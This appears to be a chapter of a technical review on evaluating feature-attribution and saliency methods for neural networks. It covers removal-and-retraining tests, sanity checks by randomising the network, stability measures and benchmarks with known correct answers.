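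| Ranking used to remove pixels | Accuracy after retraining (low is good) |
|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| Random | 63.53% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |

Three popular methods did worse than random, while two little-known ones, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better. Both start from the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image. VarGrad takes the variance of these gradients, and SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did no better than random. Squaring alone moved the three popular methods slightly ahead of random, so their poor results came partly from ranking strongly negative pixels as the least important.

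Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because it measures which pixels are informative in the data, not which ones the original model used. ROAR retrains the network, which can then use parts of the image that the original ignored. For example, the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow might learn to recognise the animals if an experimenter greyed out the snow in every photograph and retrained it. Its accuracy would then stay high, so the heatmap that correctly marked the snow would get a bad score.

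Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that ROAR evaluates a different network, but argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They accepted that ROAR does not suit models that ignore some of their inputs, such as a rule that uses only one of two redundant features, but thought it valid for neural networks, where every feature can contribute. The disagreement therefore depends on how often a trained network fails to use informative inputs. People often want explanations in order to find such faults, so it seems risky to assume that they are rare.

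Song, Cha and Seo (2023) proved in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution can score better on ROAR while containing no information about the model. Their example amounts to two coin tosses, where the correct label is the result of the first. A model may rely on either coin, and a faithful attribution marks the one it relies on. If that is the second coin, removing it leaves the first, and a retrained model can still predict the label. An attribution that always marks the first coin, whatever the model does, scores better than the faithful one because removing that coin forces the retrained model to guess.

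### Hiding the shape of the hole

Gevaert and colleagues also pointed out that a retrained network may learn from the position and shape of the grey areas. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they trained a network only on the masks, which record the pixels an attribution would remove. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

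This leak can give good explanations low scores. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, and removing the object leaves a hole in the same place. The retrained network can get the answer from the hole's position, so its accuracy does not fall and the attribution scores poorly.

Rong and colleagues therefore fill in missing pixels so that the replacements are hard to detect. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each direct neighbour by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. They then add a little random noise so that the network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact values. As a check, they trained another network to detect replaced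 pixels. It made almost no mistakes when the replacement was a fixed colour, but many more with this method.

Filling in the removed pixels, instead of setting them to a fixed colour, made the rankings more consistent. Rong and colleagues compared eight attribution methods by removing the most relevant pixels first, where a better method makes accuracy fall faster, and by removing the least relevant first, where a better method makes it fall more slowly. With a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. With filled pixels, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.58. One smoothed version of Integrated Gradients ranked worst of four variants in one order and best in the other when a fixed colour was used, but first in both with filled pixels.

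Retraining also made much less difference. The correlations between rankings with and without it were 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, up from 0.15 and 0.09 with a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was unnecessary and named the version without it ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took less than 1% of ROAR's running time, about half a minute instead of more than an hour for one method. It also uses the original network to classify the altered images, which avoids the objection that the test evaluates a different model.

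Agreement between the removal orders is only indirect evidence that ROAD measures faithfulness. As with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, a method could do well in one order and badly in the other, and Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement might not be desirable. Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours can also restore some of the information the test was supposed to remove.

Song and colleagues found another problem that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They applied two simple filters to attribution maps for three collections of photographs. One filter blurred the map, and the other replaced each value with the largest value nearby. Neither filter used the image or the network, so neither could add information about how the network worked. Yet blurring improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the mean ROAD score in 78 of 81. The other filter improved the ROAR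 score in 74 comparisons and the ROAD score in 76. Many of the differences were small, and Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, showed no clear pattern.

Blurring may sometimes improve a ranking legitimately, because averaging neighbouring pixels in a noisy attribution can bring the ranking closer to the truth even though it adds no information. A second experiment, on photographs of birds, is harder to explain this way. Song and colleagues removed 90% of each image, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, then retrained the network. Accuracy was 62.0% with scattered pixels and 5.3% with rectangles. Neither removal used any information about the network, but a rectangle can cover an entire bird, whereas removing scattered pixels leaves traces of every part of it.

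A comparison with random removal therefore depends on the shape of what the control removes. Hooker and colleagues observed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread widely over the image. Their random control also removed scattered pixels, so some of the two methods' lead may come from this difference in shape. Comparing each method with equally compact random areas would help to show how much. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the attributions are alongside their scores.

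### Replacement values built from the model

Modern image generators can fill a hole much more convincingly than an average of neighbouring pixels. Picard and colleagues object that this may restore the evidence the test is meant to remove. If a network recognises an animal by the snow around it and the test removes that snow, the generator will probably draw more snow. If the test removes the animal instead, the generator may fill that space with snow as well, adding to the evidence. They also show two very different masks, one random and one structured, for which a generator produced nearly the same image, so the deletion test could not have distinguished the two attributions.

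One proposed replacement image depends on the network but not on the photograph. An optimisation procedure starts from an image and adjusts it until the activity in the network's second-to-last layer is as close to zero as possible, so the final layer's output comes almost entirely from its fixed offsets. To keep the image fairly natural, the procedure holds the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average and changes only how the frequencies line up. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, which supports the idea that no single colour is neutral for all of them.

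In the paper's tests, this replacement removed more information than the existing ones while staying closer to the training data. The paper acknowledges that the optimisation may not find the best possible image. The procedure also makes the complete image uninformative, but a deletion test pastes only parts of it into a photograph, and the network may respond to those parts or to the edges around them. These improvements also don't prove that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

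*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) describes a method called Adversarial Information Masking, which "removes" a feature by replacing its value with the one from an adversarial copy of the input. This copy contains limited changes chosen to make the network fail. The method computes the changes in ten steps, each of which follows the gradient in the direction that increases the network's error. The limit on the changes is just large enough that the network does no better than chance on the full copy.

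One study compared adversarial replacement with replacement by zero and with a version of ROAD's filling, using images, sound recordings and EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The first check used random attributions, for which removing the highest-ranked features first should give the same result as removing the lowest-ranked first. The second check measured whether the two removal orders ranked the explanation methods similarly. Adversarial replacement gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 combinations of data, network and type of feature, compared with 10 for filling and 8 for replacement by zero.

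The advantage was mostly in sound and EEG. On images, adversarial replacement was the most consistent in five cases and filling in four, including all three networks trained on ImageNet. For those three networks, the correlations between the two orders were 0.76 to 0.82 for filling and 0.49 to 0.61 for adversarial replacement. For zero they were between −0.31 and −0.62, so the methods that did well in one order tended to do badly in the other. Zero still passed the check with random attributions on images almost perfectly, with an average gap between the two orders of −0.001, so passing that check does not guarantee that a replacement value will rank real methods consistently.

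The best explanation method also changed with the replacement value, as the next table shows. "Unsigned" means the ranking uses the size of each attribution and ignores its sign.

| Data | Adversarial replacement | Filling | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Sound, as a waveform | Gradient, unsigned | Integrated Gradients, unsigned | Integrated Gradients, unsigned |
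| Sound, as a spectrogram | SmoothGrad, unsigned | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG, by electrode | SmoothGrad-Squared | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG, by time | SmoothGrad-Squared | Input times gradient, unsigned | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG, by frequency | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

The pattern for sound and EEG resembles the one in the linear example. Replacement with zero changes a feature by its full value, which favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input, and Integrated Gradients won three of the five comparisons. The size of an adversarial change is limited regardless of the feature's value. If it moves both features of $x_1 + 3x_2$ by the same small amount, the score falls three times as much for $x_2$, and the gradient gives the best order. With adversarial replacement, the gradient or a smoothed version of it won all five comparisons.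 This is only a partial explanation, because some of the margins were tiny and neural networks are not linear. But it suggests that adversarial replacement also favours certain methods, namely those that measure how sensitive the network is to small changes. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that future work should also test adversarial replacement on artificial data, where the experimenter knows which features are relevant.

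## When an explanation should change and when it should stay the same

In the removal tests, the experimenter alters the input and measures how the model's output changes. The experimenter can also measure how the explanation changes. An explanation should change when the model changes, because it is meant to describe that model, but it should stay the same when the input changes in a way that makes no difference to the model.

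### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the best-known tests of the first requirement. Their parameter randomisation test has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until nothing the network learned remains.
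4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

If a method depends on what the network learned, the maps should soon look very different. Adebayo and colleagues also scrambled single layers while leaving the others intact. They compared the maps using several measures of similarity, including rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Rank correlation is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. SSIM compares two images patch by patch.

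The second test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomises the data. A network was trained on images with shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of those labels right. It could do this only by memorising them, so it did no better than chance on new images. Its saliency maps were then compared with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses gave the same explanations for CT scans as one trained on the real diagnoses, the explanations could not be showing how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

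The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Guided backpropagation's maps did change when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

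The result for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. The rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when signs were kept, but stayed high when they were ignored. In the unsigned case, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation. Yeh and colleagues found the same difference when they randomised only the final layer of a ResNet-50. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation was 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without.

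The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their attributions are zero whatever the gradient is. Any network, trained or not, therefore produces a map in the shape of the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues found that the failed maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no neural network. An edge map of a bird traces the bird, which is where a person expects the evidence to be, so a viewer can easily mistake it for an explanation.

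They also showed how a gradient map can contain edges even when the network has learned nothing. In a network with one layer of small pattern detectors, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby detectors are active. In a uniform patch of sky, the detectors all respond alike, so the gradient is the same throughout the patch. At an edge, the pattern of activity changes, and so does the gradient. The edges in the map therefore come from the network's architecture and the image.

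### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a good method fail a sanity check. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even an untrained network may respond to it. A trained network uses the digit to classify the image. A correct map marks the digit in both cases, so the two maps look alike. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which often show one object in the middle.

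They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore something that an untrained one responds to. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from the first of two groups of classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In their example maps, the gradient and guided backpropagation both marked only the espresso, while the maps for an untrained network covered both photographs. Guided backpropagation also passed a test that used digits with added shapes, where one network had learned to name the digit and another the shape.

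Although the evidence is a set of example maps rather than similarity scores, it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. It doesn't refute the criticism that the method gives nearly the same map for "tiger cat" and "boxer", because the network in the espresso task learned to disregard the baboon altogether, whereas an ordinary classifier has to recognise both animals and keep the evidence for each separate. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) checks for this fault with a separate test called Random Logit, which uses SSIM to compare the explanation for the correct class with the explanation for another class.

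In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examine why two tests rank explanation methods differently. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient on a test that scrambles the network, but much better on a removal test that replaces patches of ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, trace the conflict to two faults in the scrambling test.

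One fault is in the similarity measure. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the attributions in each patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps.

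The other fault is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful heatmap gives that pixel zero both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised a VGG-16 network from layer 12 up, LRP's heatmaps still marked the outline of a fish and left out the surface of the lake.

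Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Suppose two groups with the same number of signals feed into a neuron with random weights, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. Binder and colleagues derive a formula which implies that, when the stronger group's total is positive, the weaker group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

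Some networks change little when one layer is randomised. A ResNet, for example, has skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, and LRP's maps hardly changed. That counts against LRP in the test, although the maps should have stayed the same.

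*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffled the weights of one layer at a time and compared the new maps with the original. The correlation was about 0.1 for three of the layers and 0.92 for the fourth. The method may have missed a real change in the network, or the fourth layer may have contributed little. Telling which would require measuring how much the network's output changed.

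Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test. They conclude, rightly it seems, that it should be used only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, and that it cannot rank methods whose maps do. Their removal test isn't a neutral way to compare methods either, since its results depend on the replacement value, but the problem with noise would remain even if no other test existed.

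### Two repairs

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed a fix for each fault. The smooth version of the test reduces noise by averaging the attributions over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. It also scrambles the network from the bottom up.

The efficient version does not compare maps directly. It scrambles the entire network at once and measures whether the map has become more complex. To calculate complexity, it sorts the attribution values into bins. If $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$, the complexity of a map $e$ is $\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. With $\hat{e}$ for the map after scrambling, the score is

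$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A high score is good. Random noise used as an explanation is about as complex before the network is randomized as after, so it scores near zero instead of nearly perfectly. An edge detector also scores near zero. The reasoning is that a random network's output is more uncertain, so a faithful explanation of it should contain less information. That is plausible on average, but a random network doesn't necessarily need a more complex explanation than a trained one.

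Both repairs changed the results. With smoothing, the gradient's maps before and after scrambling became much more similar, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. In the efficient version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. No method came first on every network and dataset. Every method's maps changed to some extent, so all ten methods pass if any change counts as passing.

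Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests themselves are. A reliable test should give similar results when the image or network is disturbed slightly and different results when it is disturbed severely. They scored each version of the test on this from 0 to 1 in 16 settings. A repaired version came first in all 16, but the averages were close: 0.65 for the efficient version, 0.62 for the smooth one and 0.61 for the original. Random attributions did worse in the efficient version than in the original, as they should, but in some settings they still beat Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad by a small margin.

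The repairs have not settled how to read the scores. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026), Grad-CAM scored at or near zero on all three versions of the test, and the paper concludes that these tests do not suit Grad-CAM. The paper treats low scores as good on all three. That fits the original and smooth versions, where zero means that scrambling changed the map completely, but on the efficient version zero means that the map's complexity did not rise, which is a poor result.

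### Models that solve the same task

Another test compares explanations between good models, since people don't deploy scrambled networks. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on house-price data and 85 on wine-quality data. They kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. Then they checked how often two models' explanations of the same input had different top features.

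With SHAP, the top features differed in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. With LIME, they differed in 3% for houses and less than 0.1% for wine. One feature may really dominate in the wine data, or LIME may hide differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues leave this open.

Explanations of two models can differ without reflecting a difference between the models. If an explanation method gives two models different top features, each model's output should respond more strongly than the other's to changes in its own top feature. SHAP failed this test in 76% of cases on the housing data and 66% on the wine data.

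### Small changes to the input

The second requirement is stability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure it with the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the attributions for input $x$, and let $\delta$ be a change no larger than a chosen radius $r$. The estimate is

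$$L(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

Yeh and colleagues proposed max-sensitivity, which leaves out the division:

$$\text{SENS}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x)\|$$

A low value is good on both measures. For example, a model that outputs the larger of two numbers, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, has the gradient $(1, 0)$ at the input $(1, 0.99)$, because only $x_1$ affects the output there. Raising $x_2$ by 0.02 changes the output only from 1 to 1.01, but it changes the gradient to $(0, 1)$, which moves all the credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$. For a radius of 0.02, the max-sensitivity is the distance between these two attributions, about 1.41.

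The local Lipschitz estimate for the same input is about 200, since a change of just over 0.007 is enough to switch the gradient. The estimate grows without limit as the two numbers get closer together, while max-sensitivity stays at 1.41. This is one reason Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity. They estimate it by trying random changes, which can miss the one that alters the explanation most.

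Integrated Gradients, with zero as the replacement value, switches in the same way as the gradient. Shapley values are far more stable here, moving only from $(0.505, 0.495)$ to $(0.5, 0.51)$. But the gradient is still accurate, because the output's response to tiny changes really does switch. An explanation can therefore have low stability because it accurately describes an unstable model.

Neither measure has a natural threshold for a good score. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that methods give attributions on different scales, which makes their sensitivities hard to compare. Doubling every attribution doubles the max-sensitivity without changing the heatmap a person sees.

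### Attacks on saliency maps

An attacker can search for a small alteration to the input that changes the map as much as possible while the predicted class stays the same. Raising $x_2$ by 0.02 in the example above is an attack of this kind. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou attacked photographs this way. A person could not see the difference between the original and the altered image, and the network gave both the same label, but their saliency maps were very different.

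Such an attack matters most when someone relies on the map as evidence. A person who wanted to hide a network's use of a suspicious feature could supply an image whose map highlights something else. The attack does not prove that the original map was false. In the example with two numbers, both gradients are correct, but it would be a mistake to read either one as the whole reason for the output.

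Some explanations change even when the input stays the same. LIME chooses its masked samples at random, so running it twice on the same image can give two different explanations.

### The constant map

Stability alone is easy to achieve. A method that returns the same heatmap for every image, such as a bright spot in the centre, explains nothing, yet its max-sensitivity is exactly zero, the best possible score. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that such a method is optimal by their own measure.

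The constant map would fail the randomisation test because it stays the same when the network changes. Random noise does very well on the original randomisation test and badly on stability. Using both tests therefore excludes both of these explanations, but not every worthless one. A program could use the network's weights as the seed for a random pattern and return that pattern for every image. The pattern would be perfectly stable and would change completely whenever the weights did, yet it wouldn't explain how the network works.

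Yeh and colleagues suggest making explanations more stable only to the extent that they don't become less faithful. They proved that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, keeps its sensitivity no higher than the average sensitivity around the input. Under certain conditions, averaging also lowers the infidelity score. For gradient explanations on handwritten digits, it cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

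The two measures still conflicted on ImageNet. The explanation designed to minimise infidelity had the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33, while smoothed guided backpropagation had the lowest, 0.41. Choosing by stability alone would have meant picking a version of the method that failed the original randomisation test. Sarpong and Commey see this as a tension between describing the model at one exact input and describing its average behaviour around that input.

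### Stability when the prediction stays the same

If a change to an image makes the network classify a dog as a cat, the explanation should change too. Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate still count the changed explanation as instability. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's (2026) benchmark, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS), excludes such cases by comparing two explanations only if the network's top class is the same for both images.

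FASS uses five changes that resemble what happens to real photographs: a rotation of 15 degrees, a sideways shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise, and heavy JPEG compression. The FASS score for each pair of maps is the average of three measures. SSIM measures how similar the maps are in spatial structure. The rank correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, measures how similar their pixel rankings are. The third measure is the overlap between the 100 highest of the 150,528 values in each map.

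Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested four methods on four networks and about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. One of the methods, GradientSHAP, approximates Shapley values with gradients. The middle columns of the table give the three separate scores for ImageNet.

| Method | SSIM | Rank score | Top-100 overlap | FASS, ImageNet | FASS, CIFAR-10 | FASS, COCO |
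|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

Grad-CAM was the most stable method for every combination of network and dataset. The other three were less stable than their scores in the table suggest, because the rank score is a rescaled correlation that gives two maps with unrelated orders 0.5 instead of zero. LIME's score of 0.582 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16, and the 0.603 for Integrated Gradients to 0.21. A correlation of 0.16 is very weak, though Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar read LIME's score as a sign that its ranking is comparatively well preserved.

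Part of Grad-CAM's lead comes from its coarse maps. On some of these networks it produces a 7 by 7 grid with cells 32 pixels wide after enlargement, so a 20-pixel shift is smaller than one cell. FASS compares the maps pixel by pixel without first undoing the rotation or shift, so when a dog moves 20 pixels to the right, a detailed and correct map moves with it and scores lower. This is probably also part of the reason the average score is lower for rotations and shifts (0.497) than for brightness and noise (0.557).

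On average, the filter kept 34.5% of the pairs with added noise and 30.9% of those with rotation, but 1% or less for each of the other three changes. The comparison between types of change is therefore mostly between rotation and noise. For COCO, the experimenters gave each network a new final layer and apparently never trained it, so those explanations are of networks whose outputs mean little.

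Some of the published figures also contradict each other. Given the highest survival rate reported for each type of change, no dataset could average more than 41%, but the paper reports 63.3% for ImageNet. It also reports Grad-CAM scores between 0.790 and 0.829 for individual networks on ImageNet, which cannot average to the 0.722 in the table. The ranking of the methods is more believable than the exact scores, because the gaps between methods are large and the ranking is the same on all three datasets.

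The filter is a clear improvement on earlier measures, but it checks only the top class. If a network's confidence in "dog" falls from 95% to 40% after the change, the prediction still counts as the same, though a faithful explanation might well differ. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest limiting how much the confidence may change as a next step. They also stress that a method can be perfectly stable while marking irrelevant features.

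### Simplicity

Many researchers also want explanations to be simple, since people can take in only a few features at once. Bhatt and colleagues measure complexity by how widely an attribution spreads its credit. If $q_i$ is the absolute attribution of feature $i$ divided by the total for all $d$ features, the complexity is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i \ln q_i$$

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that Bhatt and colleagues' complexity measure runs from 0, when one feature has all the credit, to $\ln d$, when all $d$ features have equal shares. If two features each have half the credit, the value is 0.69. An explanation with a low value is also called sparse. Hedström and colleagues instead measure complexity by how much the attribution values vary. A map that gives every pixel the same value therefore has the highest possible complexity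 on Bhatt and colleagues' measure and the lowest on Hedström and colleagues'.

A simple explanation can be false, just as a stable one can. If a model adds up four features that all equal 1, each contributes equally, so the correct attribution has a complexity of 1.39, the maximum for four features. An attribution that gives all the credit to the first feature has a complexity of zero and is wrong about the other three. For images, a method that always gives all the credit to the top-left pixel gets a perfect score on both complexity and max-sensitivity.

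## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

Experimenters can test an explanation more directly if they already know the correct one. They arrange the data or the model so that only certain features can account for the output, then mark each explanation right or wrong. Researchers call the known answer the ground truth. They have applied this method to sparse autoencoders, language models with planted behaviours and user studies with artificial time series, but they have used it longest on image classifiers.

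### Object boxes in photographs

The simplest version uses photographs in which people have marked the objects. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) called their test the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The experimenter chooses a class that appears in the photograph, computes the heatmap for that class and finds its highest point. The method scores a hit if the point lies on an object of that class, or within 15 pixels of one. The final score is the percentage of hits for each class, averaged over the classes.

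Zhang and colleagues included a control that always pointed at the centre of the image. It scored 69.5% on 4,952 photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, since the main object is often in the middle. LRP scored slightly lower on one network, at 68.1%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results for a harder subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and another class is present. On one of their networks, the gradient scored 61.4% on this subset, compared with 42.6% for the centre. Their own method, a version of Excitation Backprop that subtracts the evidence against the class, scored 72.3%.

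The network's evidence may lie outside the object, as in the example of the car on a road. In one photograph, the map for a sink peaked on the tap. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure and suggest that it happened because taps and sinks usually appear together. But if the network recognised sinks by their taps, the map was correct. In another example, the map for "father" mostly highlights a child, and they take this map as evidence of what the network has learned. The pointing game cannot distinguish an incorrect map from a correct map of a network that relies on something outside the object. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) concludes that real photographs cannot, in general, provide a known answer, because nobody knows in advance which shortcuts a network has learned.

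### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, made their own pictures to control what predicted the label. They cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They made 1,000 pictures of each combination, so neither the object nor the scene gave any clue to the other. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

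Next they checked what each network relied on. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the same as guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Greying out the scenes had the opposite effect. These results don't give the exact importance of a dog to either network, but they show that it matters far more to the object network. The main score uses only this difference. If $G(f)$ is the average attribution that a method gives to the pasted object's pixels when it explains network $f$, the model contrast score is

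$$\text{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

A higher score is better. A method that gave every pixel zero would correctly assign no importance to the dog in the scene network, but its contrast would be zero.

Yang and Kim added two scores that test for false positives. One is the percentage of pictures in which the scene network's map gives the pasted object less attribution than the part of the scene it covers. For the other, they add a dog whose pixels they have optimised so that it barely affects the output. The attribution in that part of the picture should then change by no more than 10%.

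Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the saliency methods. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on both tests for false positives, while most other methods failed the test with the adjusted dog on more than 80% of the pictures. Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed with the importance of the dog, which is consistent with its failure on the randomisation test. The plain gradient had few false positives but low contrast, so the ranking again depended on the choice of score.

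### Questions about rendered scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured shapes on a plain grey surface. A network receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that drew the scene also records which pixels belong to the sphere. Questions about the same picture can concern different objects, so a correct explanation map has to change with the question. The test doesn't alter the pictures or the network, so it avoids out-of-distribution inputs.

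Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures with 39,761 simple questions about a single object, and the network answered 98.2% of these correctly. They scored the maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on the target object:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\text{attribution on the target's pixels}}{\text{attribution on all pixels}}$$

Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie on the target, where K is the number of pixels in the target. The table gives averages over the questions that the network answered correctly. The last column gives mass accuracy with every object in the scene counted as part of the target.

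| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues chose the settings for each method that scored highest on the same questions used to compare the methods. Integrated Gradients reached 0.71 when the replacement value was the average colour of the pictures, but only 0.27 when it was black. Samek, one of those colleagues, helped develop LRP.

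These results contradict those of the randomisation test, which guided backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation did more than trace edges here, because about four fifths of the attribution it placed on objects went to the right object, whereas an edge detector would spread its attribution over all of them. Arras and colleagues suspect that scrambling a network is too unlike explaining a real prediction to rank methods well.

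Grad-CAM's poor result may have more to do with this network than with the method in general. The network processes the picture first and combines it with the question only after the last convolutional layer. The grids that Grad-CAM adds together are therefore the same for every question about a picture, and only their weights change. Averaging the gradient over each grid also discards information about which location the question concerns. Object size also matters, since Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 on large objects. Yang and Kim's pasted objects were a third to a half the size of the scene, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse map much better.

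### Birds with removable parts

Recording the target's pixels shows where the evidence should be, but not how much each piece matters. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured both in *FunnyBirds*. They designed several beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings, which can form 2,592 different birds, and chose 50 combinations at random as species. They generated 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

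To measure how much a beak matters, the experimenter renders the same bird without it and records how far the network's score for the species falls. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not out of distribution. If the remaining parts fit several species, the network learns to treat those species as equally likely. The new picture shows what was behind the beak, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a value to fill in the missing pixels.

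Hesse and colleagues add up an explanation's attributions within each part, rank the parts by these totals, and compare that ranking with the ranking by measured falls. The score is the average rank correlation, rescaled as in FASS so that 0.5 means the two rankings are unrelated. Other tests check whether an explanation identifies enough parts to recognise the species, whether it leaves out irrelevant parts, and whether it highlights different parts for different species.

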